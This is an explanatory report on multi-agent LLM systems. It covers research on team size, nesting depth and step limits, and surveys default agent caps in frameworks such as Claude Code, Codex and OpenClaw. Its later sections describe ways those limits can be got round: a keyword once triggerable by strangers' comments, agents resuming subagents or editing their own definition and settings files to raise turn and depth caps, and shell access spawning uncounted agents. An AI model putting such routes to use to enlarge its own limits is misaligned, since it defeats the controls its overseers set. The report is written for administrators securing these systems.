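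SAIGE, a method from Yuan and colleagues, starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge. On everyday tasks, it raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 53.6 to 71.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 62.3 to 74.4. Yuan and colleagues didn't fix a token budget, but in both cases SAIGE read slightly fewer tokens than the single agent, though it wrote more. The gain is therefore hard to explain by extra token use alone, unlike the one Anthropic reported for its Research feature.

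### How mistakes spread between agents

A team's structure affects whether anyone catches a mistake. Kim and colleagues estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused, on a scale where a single agent scores 1. The figure was 4.4 for teams with a lead, 7.8 for agents that debated with each other, and 17.2 for independent agents, whose answers a program joined without comparing them.

Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents failed 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2, so the figure of 17.2 doesn't mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, their measure of spreading errors no longer had a statistically significant effect on success.

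A lead agent can catch contradictions before it writes the final answer, but more communication can cause errors. Coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 12.4% in teams that combined a lead with direct messages between workers, compared with 1.8% in teams whose workers communicated only with the lead.

Seeing another agent's answer can be harmful. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,211 failed runs in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds. Most failures came from poor correction or poor group decisions, and many began after the agents first saw each other's answers. A correct minority answer could be lost because the other agents agreed too early. The risk is greater in an AutoGen group chat than in an agent tree whose subagents report only to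 their parent.

### Comparisons with equal budgets

Kim and colleagues gave every system the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but total token use still differed. Teams with a lead succeeded almost as often as single agents (46.3% against 46.6%) but had only about a third as many successes per token, so they must have used about three times as many tokens overall.

A team also had to spread the same reasoning budget over more turns. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns, with about 670 reasoning tokens per turn, while a team with a lead averaged 27.7 turns, with about 170 tokens per turn. Kim and colleagues conclude that the budget is too small for more than three or four agents. That conclusion applies when agents divide a fixed budget, which Claude Code's subagents don't do by default.

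Single agents also did well in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), which gave single agents and teams equal budgets of thinking tokens. The single agents matched or beat the teams on questions that required connecting several facts. The paper's theoretical argument uses the data processing inequality, a result from information theory which implies that a summary can't contain more information about a source than the source itself. Every report from one agent to another can lose information that a single agent would still have in its context. The argument assumes that the single agent makes good use of everything it has read, which becomes harder as the context grows.

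Kim and colleagues also proposed a rule for when to use a team. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The expression is zero when P is about 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Below that, a team should help, and above it, a team should hurt. The rule predicted the direction of the effect in 15 of 16 tests on coding and command-line tasks, where Kim and colleagues counted only the best of the four team structures. But the estimate of 0.040 is so uncertain that its true value could be zero or negative, so the 45% threshold is only approximate.

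Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service, with six smaller models and about 7,950 simulated conversations. In each team, one agent planned and talked to the customer, another used the database and a third gave advice on company policy. Yang and Shi capped the tokens the team could write in a conversation, basing the cap on how much the single agent wrote without one.

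The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid combinations of model and task, and tied in the other. In the 12 combinations that Yang and Shi used for their main estimate, the team's success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average. In two combinations where the 45% rule predicted a gain, the team did worse by 13 and 22 points. Many conversations failed because the team ran out of budget or took no action. Without the budget ceiling, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

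Part of this loss may come from the team's design. The planning agent didn't have the descriptions of the database tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change data weren't carried out exactly as written. The model used to simulate the customer also affected the results. In the combination that ended in a tie, using a different model for the customer gave the team a 10-point lead.

### How many agents to use

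Kim and colleagues also tried teams of three, five, seven and nine agents with two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, teams with a lead agent gained little from having more than five agents.

Larger teams also took disproportionately more turns. For n agents, the average number of turns across team structures roughly followed

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

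This gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. Communication causes much of the growth, since three independent agents needed 11.4 turns and three debating agents needed 26.1. Subagents that only report to their parent may therefore avoid some of this growth.

In web development, token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents, according to *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026). Total use kept rising as the team grew, so eight agents was not the cheapest team size. For example, eight agents using 50,000 tokens each would use 400,000 in total, while four using 60,000 each would use 240,000.

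Yuan and colleagues got their best scores with a cap of four agents, including the lead. Raising the cap to six lowered the score on everyday tasks from 71.8 to 64.0 and nearly doubled the tokens read. On research tasks, it lowered the score from 55.2 to 53.7 and more than doubled the tokens read. The everyday tasks averaged 2.82 bridges. Cutting a connected graph at every bridge leaves one more part than it had bridges, so these tasks divided into about four parts, and additional agents had no natural part to work on.

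Filling in a table with 50 rows involves far more independent work than a task with three bridges. *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to lead parallel searches and fill in large tables. It scored 40.0% for correct table entries, against 28.1% for a single-agent version of the same size. The score kept improving as more parallel subagents were added, while giving an agent more turns soon stopped helping.

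These results suggest that OpenClaw's default of five active children per agent is a reasonable size for one team. Claude Code's default limit of 20 agents at once is higher than the best team size in most of these tests, but a run can use fewer, and a wide search may need that many.

### Recursive language models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of depths. In the paper's method, a program stores a long input as a variable instead of putting it all in the model's context. The model then writes code that reads parts of the input and calls models to process them.

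The maximum depth determines what those calls can do. At depth 0, the model can run code but can't call another model. At depth 1, its code can call models that answer without running code. At depth 2 and above, the called models can also write code and call other models, so depth 2 is the first setting that resembles an agent with subagents.

Zhang and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5, with the cheaper GPT-5-mini handling GPT-5's calls. They reported costs but didn't hold token use equal.

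| Model and task | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| GPT-5, questions about code | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, research in 1,000 documents | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, classifying and counting entries | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, comparing pairs of entries | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, questions about code | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
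| Qwen3-Coder, research in 1,000 documents | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, classifying and counting entries | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, comparing pairs of entries | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5 gained most from depth when comparing pairs of list entries. A list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs, so the work quickly becomes too large for one context. Increasing the depth from 1 to 3 raised the score from 58 to 76, while the average cost rose only from 33 to 39 cents. The test had just 20 questions, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

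Greater depth often raised Qwen3-Coder's costs and lowered its scores. On questions about code, it scored 66 without any calls, at an average cost of $0.18, and 44 with depth 3, at a cost of $1.65. Zhang and colleagues attribute this kind of result to syntax errors in the model's code, which recur in the calls it makes.

Each agent's reliability matters more in a deeper chain, as a simple calculation shows. If each of four agents does its part correctly 99% of the time, and none can repair another's mistake, the chain succeeds 96% of the time. At 90% per agent, it succeeds 66% of the time.

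Average costs can also hide a few very expensive runs. When GPT-5 classified and counted entries at depth 2, runs cost $1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $3.25. A spending cap would be useful here even if the extra layer was usually worth the cost.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated two of the tests with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Neither model scored higher at depth 2 than at depth 1 on either test. DeepSeek found a phrase hidden in a long text every time without recursion, 85% of the time at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2. In one failure, DeepSeek was asked for the "magic numbers" in the text and answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

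The average time for that task rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Some of this delay could be avoidable, because Zhang and colleagues' implementation makes its calls one after another.

Wang's test used only 20 questions and one run per setting, so the fall from 85% to 70% amounts to three questions. DeepSeek's gain on classifying and counting, from 0% without recursion to 42.1% at depth 1, is also doubtful, because in an early run that scored 0%, the model had found the answers but written them in the wrong format. Kimi K2's score on the same task fell from 86.6% without recursion to 60% at depth 1 and 55% at depth 2.

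### Nesting with a fixed number of agents

Yuan and colleagues varied depth and the number of agents together, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and SAIGE. The table gives the scores on everyday tasks, where a single agent scored 53.6.

| Maximum agents, including the lead | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
| -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 2 | 62.5 | – | – |
| 3 | 69.3 | 67.9 | – |
| 4 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| 5 | 67.3 | 58.3 | 58.8 |
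| 6 | 64.0 | 60.2 | 56.8 |

Depth 1 was best in every row that allows a comparison. With four agents, allowing depth 3 also increased the tokens read by 47%. Research tasks followed the same pattern, but with four agents, depths 1 and 2 differed by only 0.4 points, which could be chance.

These trees are much smaller than products allow. With four agents, a tree can reach depth 3 only as a single chain, whereas Claude Code's default depth allows 155 subagents if each parent starts five. The experiment therefore tests whether a few agents should nest or work in parallel, but not whether a task with 100 parts needs intermediate coordinators.

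Yuan and colleagues used pilot experiments to choose their limits, which happened to match those in Codex. Codex allowed one layer of subagents by default in May 2026, and its newer multi-agent version allowed four threads, including the main one, in April. But the study used SAIGE to decide when to start subagents, so the results don't show how well Codex delegates on its own.

### How deep agents go without a tight cap

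Agents don't usually nest deeply even when they can. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) reports an average maximum depth of 2.9 across 14,148 runs of DOLORES, an agent that can call itself repeatedly. Only 12 runs went past depth 10, and all of them eventually stopped. The paper recommends a cap such as 10 for practical use, which would affect fewer than one run in a thousand.

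A cap of three would affect many more runs, since the average was already close to three. These counts don't show whether the deeper calls improved the answers, so they aren't enough to determine which cap is better.

Other researchers have chosen lower limits, mostly as a precaution. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* sets a default of three. *AgentSpawn* (2026) proposes three levels for coding agents, including the lead agent, so it allows two layers of subagents. It limits depth because deeper trees risk more coordination work, and it leaves limits that adapt to the task as an open problem. Starting subagents raised AgentSpawn's average token use per task from 87,000 to 134,000.

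In theory, however, deeper recursion can help. According to *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), recursion to a fixed depth adds no computational power over a model with a single context, while unlimited depth adds exponentially more. For example, a model facing 50 yes-or-no choices could make one and call itself to handle the rest. It could search every combination this way while keeping little text in each context. But there are about a quadrillion combinations, so the theorem doesn't show that such a search is practical.

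The paper also answers the concern that errors accumulate with depth. An early mistake could also spread through the work of a single agent carrying out the same long series of steps. The comparison between deep and shallow trees therefore depends on whether the extra layers add steps or only divide steps that the task needs anyway.

Training may change the best depth. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains models to decide when to delegate to copies of themselves, how to describe the subtask and how to combine the results. The training still uses explicit limits on depth and on each agent's steps. Models trained this way may make better use of extra layers than the models in Wang's test, which had no such training.

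### Repeated steps and missed stopping conditions

Agents often fail to stop at the right time. Researchers at UC Berkeley created MAST, a classification of 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives these shares of failures:

- Repeating earlier steps without progress: 15.7%.
- Not recognising that the task is complete: 12.4%.
- Stopping before the task is complete: 6.2%.

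Repeating steps and failing to recognize when to stop account for 28.1% of failures, more than four times the share for stopping too early. This supports a limit on steps, but it doesn't show that repetition caused the failures. In the same paper's tests of agents that investigate the causes of problems, Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. A rule that stopped an agent at its first repeated step would have ended most of the successful runs early.

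Step limits can also cause failures. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) examined failed runs from three systems. Reaching the round limit accounted for 17.24% of failures in a coding system built with AutoGen, 5.26% in RCLAgent and none in SWE-Agent. The samples were probably small, since these percentages match 5 failures out of 29 and 1 out of 19. Wrong code caused 48.28% of the AutoGen system's failures, and a higher round limit would help with those only if the agents used the extra rounds to find and fix their errors.

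## Who sets the limits and who can change them

The company or project behind each framework chooses the default limits. Whoever writes the program or edits the configuration file can then change them. In Claude Code and Codex, this is usually the user. An administrator can ban subagents in Claude Code, but it is harder to set a maximum number that users can't exceed. The model decides how many agents to start within the cap, but it normally can't raise the cap unless it can change the configuration.

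### Defaults and where to change them

| Framework (maker) and date | Default | Where to change it | Can the user raise it? | Can the model raise it? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| LangGraph (LangChain), late 2026 | 10,007 steps in Python, 25 in JavaScript | Run configuration, or an environment variable in Python | If the application allows it | No |
| Agents SDK (OpenAI), 2026 | 10 turns per run | Code | If the application allows it | No |
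| AutoGen 0.7.5 (Microsoft) | None for most teams, 20 turns in Magentic-One | Code | If the application allows it | No |
| CrewAI (CrewAI), 2026 | 20 or 25 iterations per task | Code or the crew's configuration file | If the application allows it | No |
| Open Deep Research (LangChain), 2025 | 5 researchers per round, 6 rounds | The program's configuration | If the application allows it | No |
| Responses API (OpenAI), July 2026 | 3 active subagents | Each request | If the application allows it | No |
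| Claude Code subagents (Anthropic), November 2026 | 3 layers, 20 at once | Environment variables or a settings file | Yes | Only by changing the configuration |
| Claude Code workflows (Anthropic), October 2026 | 16 at once, 1,000 per run | Environment variable, for the first number only | Up to 256 at once | Only by changing the configuration |
| Claude Code print mode (Anthropic), 2026 | No turn or spending limit | Command-line options | Yes | No |
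| Codex (OpenAI), September 2026 | Codex chooses the cap on open threads | The user's or project's configuration file | Yes | Only by changing the configuration |
| OpenClaw (OpenClaw), autumn 2026 | 5 layers, 5 active children per agent, 8 at once | Configuration file | Yes, except for the layers | Only by changing the configuration |

For the programming libraries and OpenAI's API, the user is a person using an application that a developer built. A customer of an airline's chatbot, for example, can't see or raise its turn limit. The model can't either, unless the developer gives it a tool for that.

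Developers set the subagent cap for each request in OpenAI's Responses API and for each session in its Agents API. An application could therefore allow ten subagents for paying customers and two for everyone else.

Makers also fix a maximum for some settings, such as OpenClaw's five layers. Claude Code's cap on concurrent subagents has no such maximum, so a user could set it to 5,000.

### When settings disagree

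A company, a project and a user may each choose a different value for the same setting. In Codex, the company's value takes priority when the program starts. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes managed defaults, which override the user's configuration file and any `--config` values from the command line.

Suppose a user's file allows 12 open threads, the user starts Codex with an option that raises this to 20, and the administrator's managed default is 4. Codex starts with a cap of 4. Users can change settings during a session, but Codex restores the managed values the next time it starts.

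A project can also have its own Codex configuration file, so a repository's maintainers can affect how many agents run on other people's computers. Codex reduces this risk by checking whether the user trusts the project. Since version 0.169.0 (13 November 2026), `codex exec` has ignored project configuration in untrusted directories, even when the user lets Codex edit files there, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026). A user who wants the project's settings can add `--trust`.

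Claude Code has a fixed order for subagent definitions, which can include turn limits and lists of tools. If several definitions have the same name, Anthropic gives this order of priority, from highest to lowest:

1. Managed settings from an administrator
2. Definitions that the user passes with `--agents` when starting Claude Code
3. The project's definitions
4. The user's personal definitions
5. Definitions from plugins

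For example, a project might define a `reviewer` with a limit of 20 turns, while a user has a personal `reviewer` with 100. Claude Code uses the project's version. The user can get 100 turns by passing a definition with `--agents`, unless the administrator has also deployed a `reviewer`.

This order applies only to definitions with the same name. The user could copy the administrator's reviewer, name the copy `long-reviewer` and give it any number of turns. An administrator's definition therefore controls one named subagent but doesn't cap turns for subagents in general.

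### Whether an administrator can fix a maximum

Codex has a stronger control, called requirements, that users can't override. If a user's setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the user. OpenAI describes requirements for approval rules, sandbox modes, web search, hooks and external tool servers, but doesn't describe any for the number of agents or layers of nesting. An administrator can set a thread cap in the managed defaults, but users may be able to raise it during a session.

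Requirements can also fix feature flags, which turn parts of Codex on or off, but this may no longer reliably ban subagents. According to Releasebot, Codex has shown a warning since version 0.168.0 (12 November 2026) if a configuration sets `features.multi_agent`. The warning directs users to `agents.enabled`, which is not among the feature flags that administrators can fix.

When a user signs in with a Business or Enterprise account, Codex can download these requirements from OpenAI. If the download fails and Codex has no valid saved copy, it runs without them. An administrator can avoid this by installing a requirements file on each computer.

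A file's location also affects who can edit it. On Linux and macOS, both the requirements and the managed defaults can be in `/etc/codex`, where ordinary users normally can't edit files. On Windows, the managed defaults are in the user's home folder, so the user can probably change them.

In Claude Code, an administrator can turn off all workflows through managed settings or the admin page. A permission rule that denies the `Agent` tool stops Claude from delegating to subagents. To set a maximum instead, an administrator should be able to put the depth and concurrency variables in managed settings, because Claude Code accepts them in a settings file. The administrator may want to test whether a user can still override them from the command line.

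Even if the variables stay in effect, users can avoid the concurrency cap by turning on ultracode, a mode in which Claude Code doesn't enforce the cap. Anthropic offers no managed setting that blocks ultracode alone. An administrator who needs a firm cap on ordinary subagents therefore also has to turn off workflows, which makes ultracode unavailable.

Another option is a hook, a script that Claude Code runs when certain events happen. A hook in managed settings can run before every tool call, including calls by subagents, and block it. An administrator could write one that counts calls to the `Agent` tool and blocks any after the 50th. This would restore a total cap, which Claude Code removed in August 2026.

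The script would have to update its counter safely when several agents make calls at once. It also wouldn't count finished subagents that Claude resumes, because Claude uses a different tool for that. Workflow agents would probably go uncounted too, since a script starts them.

### The model's choice below the cap

With a cap of 20, Claude may start up to 20 subagents, or none, depending on the task and its instructions. This choice has a large effect on cost, but it doesn't let Claude change the cap.

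In a few cases, the model can get around a user's limit. Claude can do so by resuming finished subagents, and in May 2026 Codex could set a longer time limit for its batch workers. The model writing a Claude Code workflow can also give an agent more time before it counts as stalled, but it can't change the limit of 1,000 total agents per run.

When too many subagents are running, Claude Code refuses to start another and returns an error message that includes an instruction not to retry. This prevents a series of failed calls, but Claude may not try again even if a running subagent finishes a minute later.

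Codex's depth error instead instructs the agent to do the task itself, while LangChain's research agent invites another attempt with fewer researchers.

### Codex's delegation modes

Codex also has modes that affect whether the model delegates at all. Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, lists three values for a setting called `multiAgentMode`:

- `none` leaves the subagent tools available but gives the model no instruction about when to use them.
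- `explicitRequestOnly`, the default, instructs the model to start subagents only if the user asks for them or for parallel work.
- `proactive` lets the model delegate without a request when this would make the work substantially faster or better.

These modes change the model's instructions but not the cap on how many threads it may open. If a user in the default mode asks for more subagents than the cap allows, Codex will refuse the extra ones. A model in `proactive` mode is likely to reach the cap more often.

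A mode stays active until someone changes it. In an article from June, Vaughan suggests using `proactive` while Codex analyses code and then switching to explicit requests for the summary. The program has to send the new mode for the second turn. If it leaves the field out, Codex stays in `proactive` mode.

Vaughan's June article calls the first mode "disabled" and says it prevents delegation, but the September article says that `none` leaves the tools available. The September article also doesn't make clear whether users must turn on a separate `multi_agent_mode` feature before choosing a mode. Users who want to prevent delegation can set `agents.enabled` to `false`, which OpenAI documents as the way to disable the tools.

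Vaughan links the `proactive` mode to a bug report from June 2026 in which a user's weekly token allowance ran out 20 to 50 times as fast as with a single agent. The log had 632 entries for concurrent session loops within one second, but Codex had created only 248 sessions over two days, so 632 isn't a reliable count of how many agents ran at once.

In May 2026, OpenAI stated that Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. By September, Codex could also start them if a skill (a reusable set of instructions) or the project's `AGENTS.md` file (instructions for agents working on the project) called for it. Someone who adds "use one subagent per file" to `AGENTS.md` can therefore increase the number of agents for everyone who works on that project with Codex.

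ChatGPT Work, which runs agents on OpenAI's servers, offers a similar choice. At most intelligence levels, the user has to ask for subagents. At the highest level, Ultra, ChatGPT can start them on its own when parallel work would help. Ultra is available only for some accounts and models.

### Claude Code's advice to start fewer agents

The July 2026 updates changed Claude's behavior as well as Claude Code's enforced limits. Subagents became less likely to pass on their whole task. When Claude reaches a limit, it now does the work itself or asks the user to raise the limit, leaving the user to decide whether more agents are worth the cost.

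Version 2.1.219, from 24 July, also gave workflows a default size guideline. This is advice to Claude about how many agents to use when it writes a workflow. Anthropic offers four values:

| Value | Number of agents Claude aims for |
| :- | :- |
| `small` | Fewer than 5 |
| `medium` | Fewer than 10 |
| `large` | Fewer than 50 |
| `unrestricted` | Whatever suits the task |

The default is `medium`, or `small` for users on the Pro plan with version 2.1.271 or later. Before July's change, it was `unrestricted`.

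A user can override the guideline in a prompt. If a user with the `small` setting asks for a separate agent to audit each of 80 files, Claude can write a workflow with 80 agents. The enforced caps still apply, so by default no more than 16 of them run at once.

Users can change the guideline in Claude Code's `/config` menu or in a settings file. If the settings file sets it, that value takes precedence and Claude Code hides the option from the menu. An administrator may therefore be able to set the guideline for a whole company, but a prompt that asks for more agents would still override it.

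The guideline can also change when Claude Code warns about a large workflow. Normally the warning appears when a run schedules more than 25 agents, but if the user chooses a guideline, its number replaces 25. A user who chooses `medium` therefore gets the warning at about 10 agents, while a user who has `medium` by default gets it at more than 25. The run continues after the warning unless the user stops it.

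### Ultracode

With ultracode on, Claude plans a workflow for each substantial task without being asked for one. A single request can lead to several workflows in a row. If a user asks for a new login system, for example, Claude might run one workflow to study the existing code, another to make the changes and a third to test them. Each run has its own limit of 1,000 agents.

The user turns this mode on with `/effort ultracode`, and it lasts for the rest of the session. A setting can also turn it on for every session. Anthropic treats the user's choice as consent to large runs, so Claude Code drops three checks:

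- It doesn't warn the user when a workflow is large.
- It doesn't enforce the cap on concurrent subagents that Claude starts with the `Agent` tool.
- In auto mode, where a classifier approves or blocks actions on the user's behalf, it doesn't ask the user to approve the first workflow.

Ultracode removes some checks but not the depth limit. So with three layers and five children per agent, Claude could have up to 155 ordinary subagents running at once instead of 20. Workflow agents keep their separate cap of 16.

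Users can also put the word `ultracode` in a prompt to run just that task as a workflow. This doesn't turn the mode on for the session, so the three checks should stay in place. The keyword doesn't change which permissions the agents need.

Since version 2.1.210, the keyword `ultracode` has worked only in a prompt that a person types. Before that, it also worked in text that reached Claude another way, such as a scheduled task or a comment on a proposed code change. If someone had set up Claude Code to read these comments, a stranger could have started a workflow at that person's expense by writing the keyword in one.

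Applications built on Anthropic's Agent SDK can label input as typed by a human, and the keyword then works there too. But if an application labels every incoming message this way, comments from strangers can trigger the keyword again.

Approval settings provide another check. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user has to approve every workflow unless they have turned off the prompt for that workflow in that project. In print mode, Claude Code doesn't show the prompt, but the user's permission rules can still block the workflow.

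### Agents that can edit their own limits

An agent that can edit files may be able to change some of its own limits. In Claude Code, the clearest example is the subagent definition file, which can include a turn limit and a list of tools. Anthropic encourages users to ask Claude to write these files. Claude Code normally detects an edit within a few seconds and uses the new definition the next time it starts that subagent.

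For example, Claude could edit a reviewer's definition file to raise its turn limit from 20 to 100, or to add the `Agent` tool so that the reviewer can start subagents. It couldn't exceed the depth cap this way, because the definition file doesn't set that cap.

The depth and concurrency caps can be set in `settings.json`, which is also an ordinary text file. If Claude changed them there, the new values would probably apply only to later sessions, because Anthropic tells users to restart Claude Code after changing another environment variable in the same file.

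Whether Claude can make such an edit depends on the permission mode:

| Permission mode | What happens when Claude tries to edit a file |
| :- | :- |
| Manual | Claude Code asks the user |
| Accept edits | Claude Code allows edits in the working directory |
| Auto | A classifier reviews commands and changes to protected directories |
| Don't ask | Claude Code blocks the edit unless a rule allows it |
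| Plan | Claude can only read |
| Bypass permissions | Claude Code skips the usual prompts |

Some actions need approval in every mode, and edits to Claude Code's main settings files are probably among them. A user who wants to be certain can add a rule that denies those edits. A hook can also inspect shell commands, since Claude could otherwise try to change the files with a command.

A subagent can't get around these checks by choosing a looser mode. Since version 2.1.267, it can bypass permissions only if the main conversation does. But the user can accidentally loosen the rules for every agent by granting a background subagent's permission request for the rest of the session, because the grant also covers the main conversation.

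A subagent's report can't grant permission on the user's behalf either. Claude Code adds a header stating that approval claims in the report have no authority from the user. It also flags reports that mention certain permission settings. If Claude follows the report's advice anyway, its tool calls must still pass the normal checks.

In Codex, the main protection is the sandbox, which limits the files an agent can change. Subagents inherit their parent's restrictions. In `workspace-write` mode, an agent can edit project files, but the sandbox should stop it from changing the user's personal configuration outside the project. The project's own `.codex/config.toml` is less secure unless Codex protects that folder separately. According to Releasebot, version 0.170.0 fixed a bug that could make child threads lose their sandbox restrictions, so users of older versions should update.

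OpenClaw applies a changed depth limit to existing agents, so an agent that could edit the configuration could raise the limit from two back to five and regain its spawn tools in the same session. OpenClaw can also restrict tools based on who sent a message. A subagent normally keeps the restrictions that applied to that sender when the subagent started, even if someone later loosens them.

Only agents started through the framework's own mechanism count toward any of these caps, so an agent with command-line access may be able to start others that are not counted.

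### Laws and standards

The framework makers choose the default limits. Where Anthropic and OpenAI explain their defaults, they give practical reasons such as cost and runaway loops, and neither cites a law or a technical standard.

The EU's AI Act requires that people can oversee and interrupt high-risk AI systems, but its article on human oversight doesn't limit the number of agents, layers or turns. A company that runs 1,000 agents in such a system would still have to make sure people can oversee them, which may be harder than with ten. Contracts and industry rules can add stricter requirements, so a company in a regulated field needs to check those before relying on a framework's defaults.
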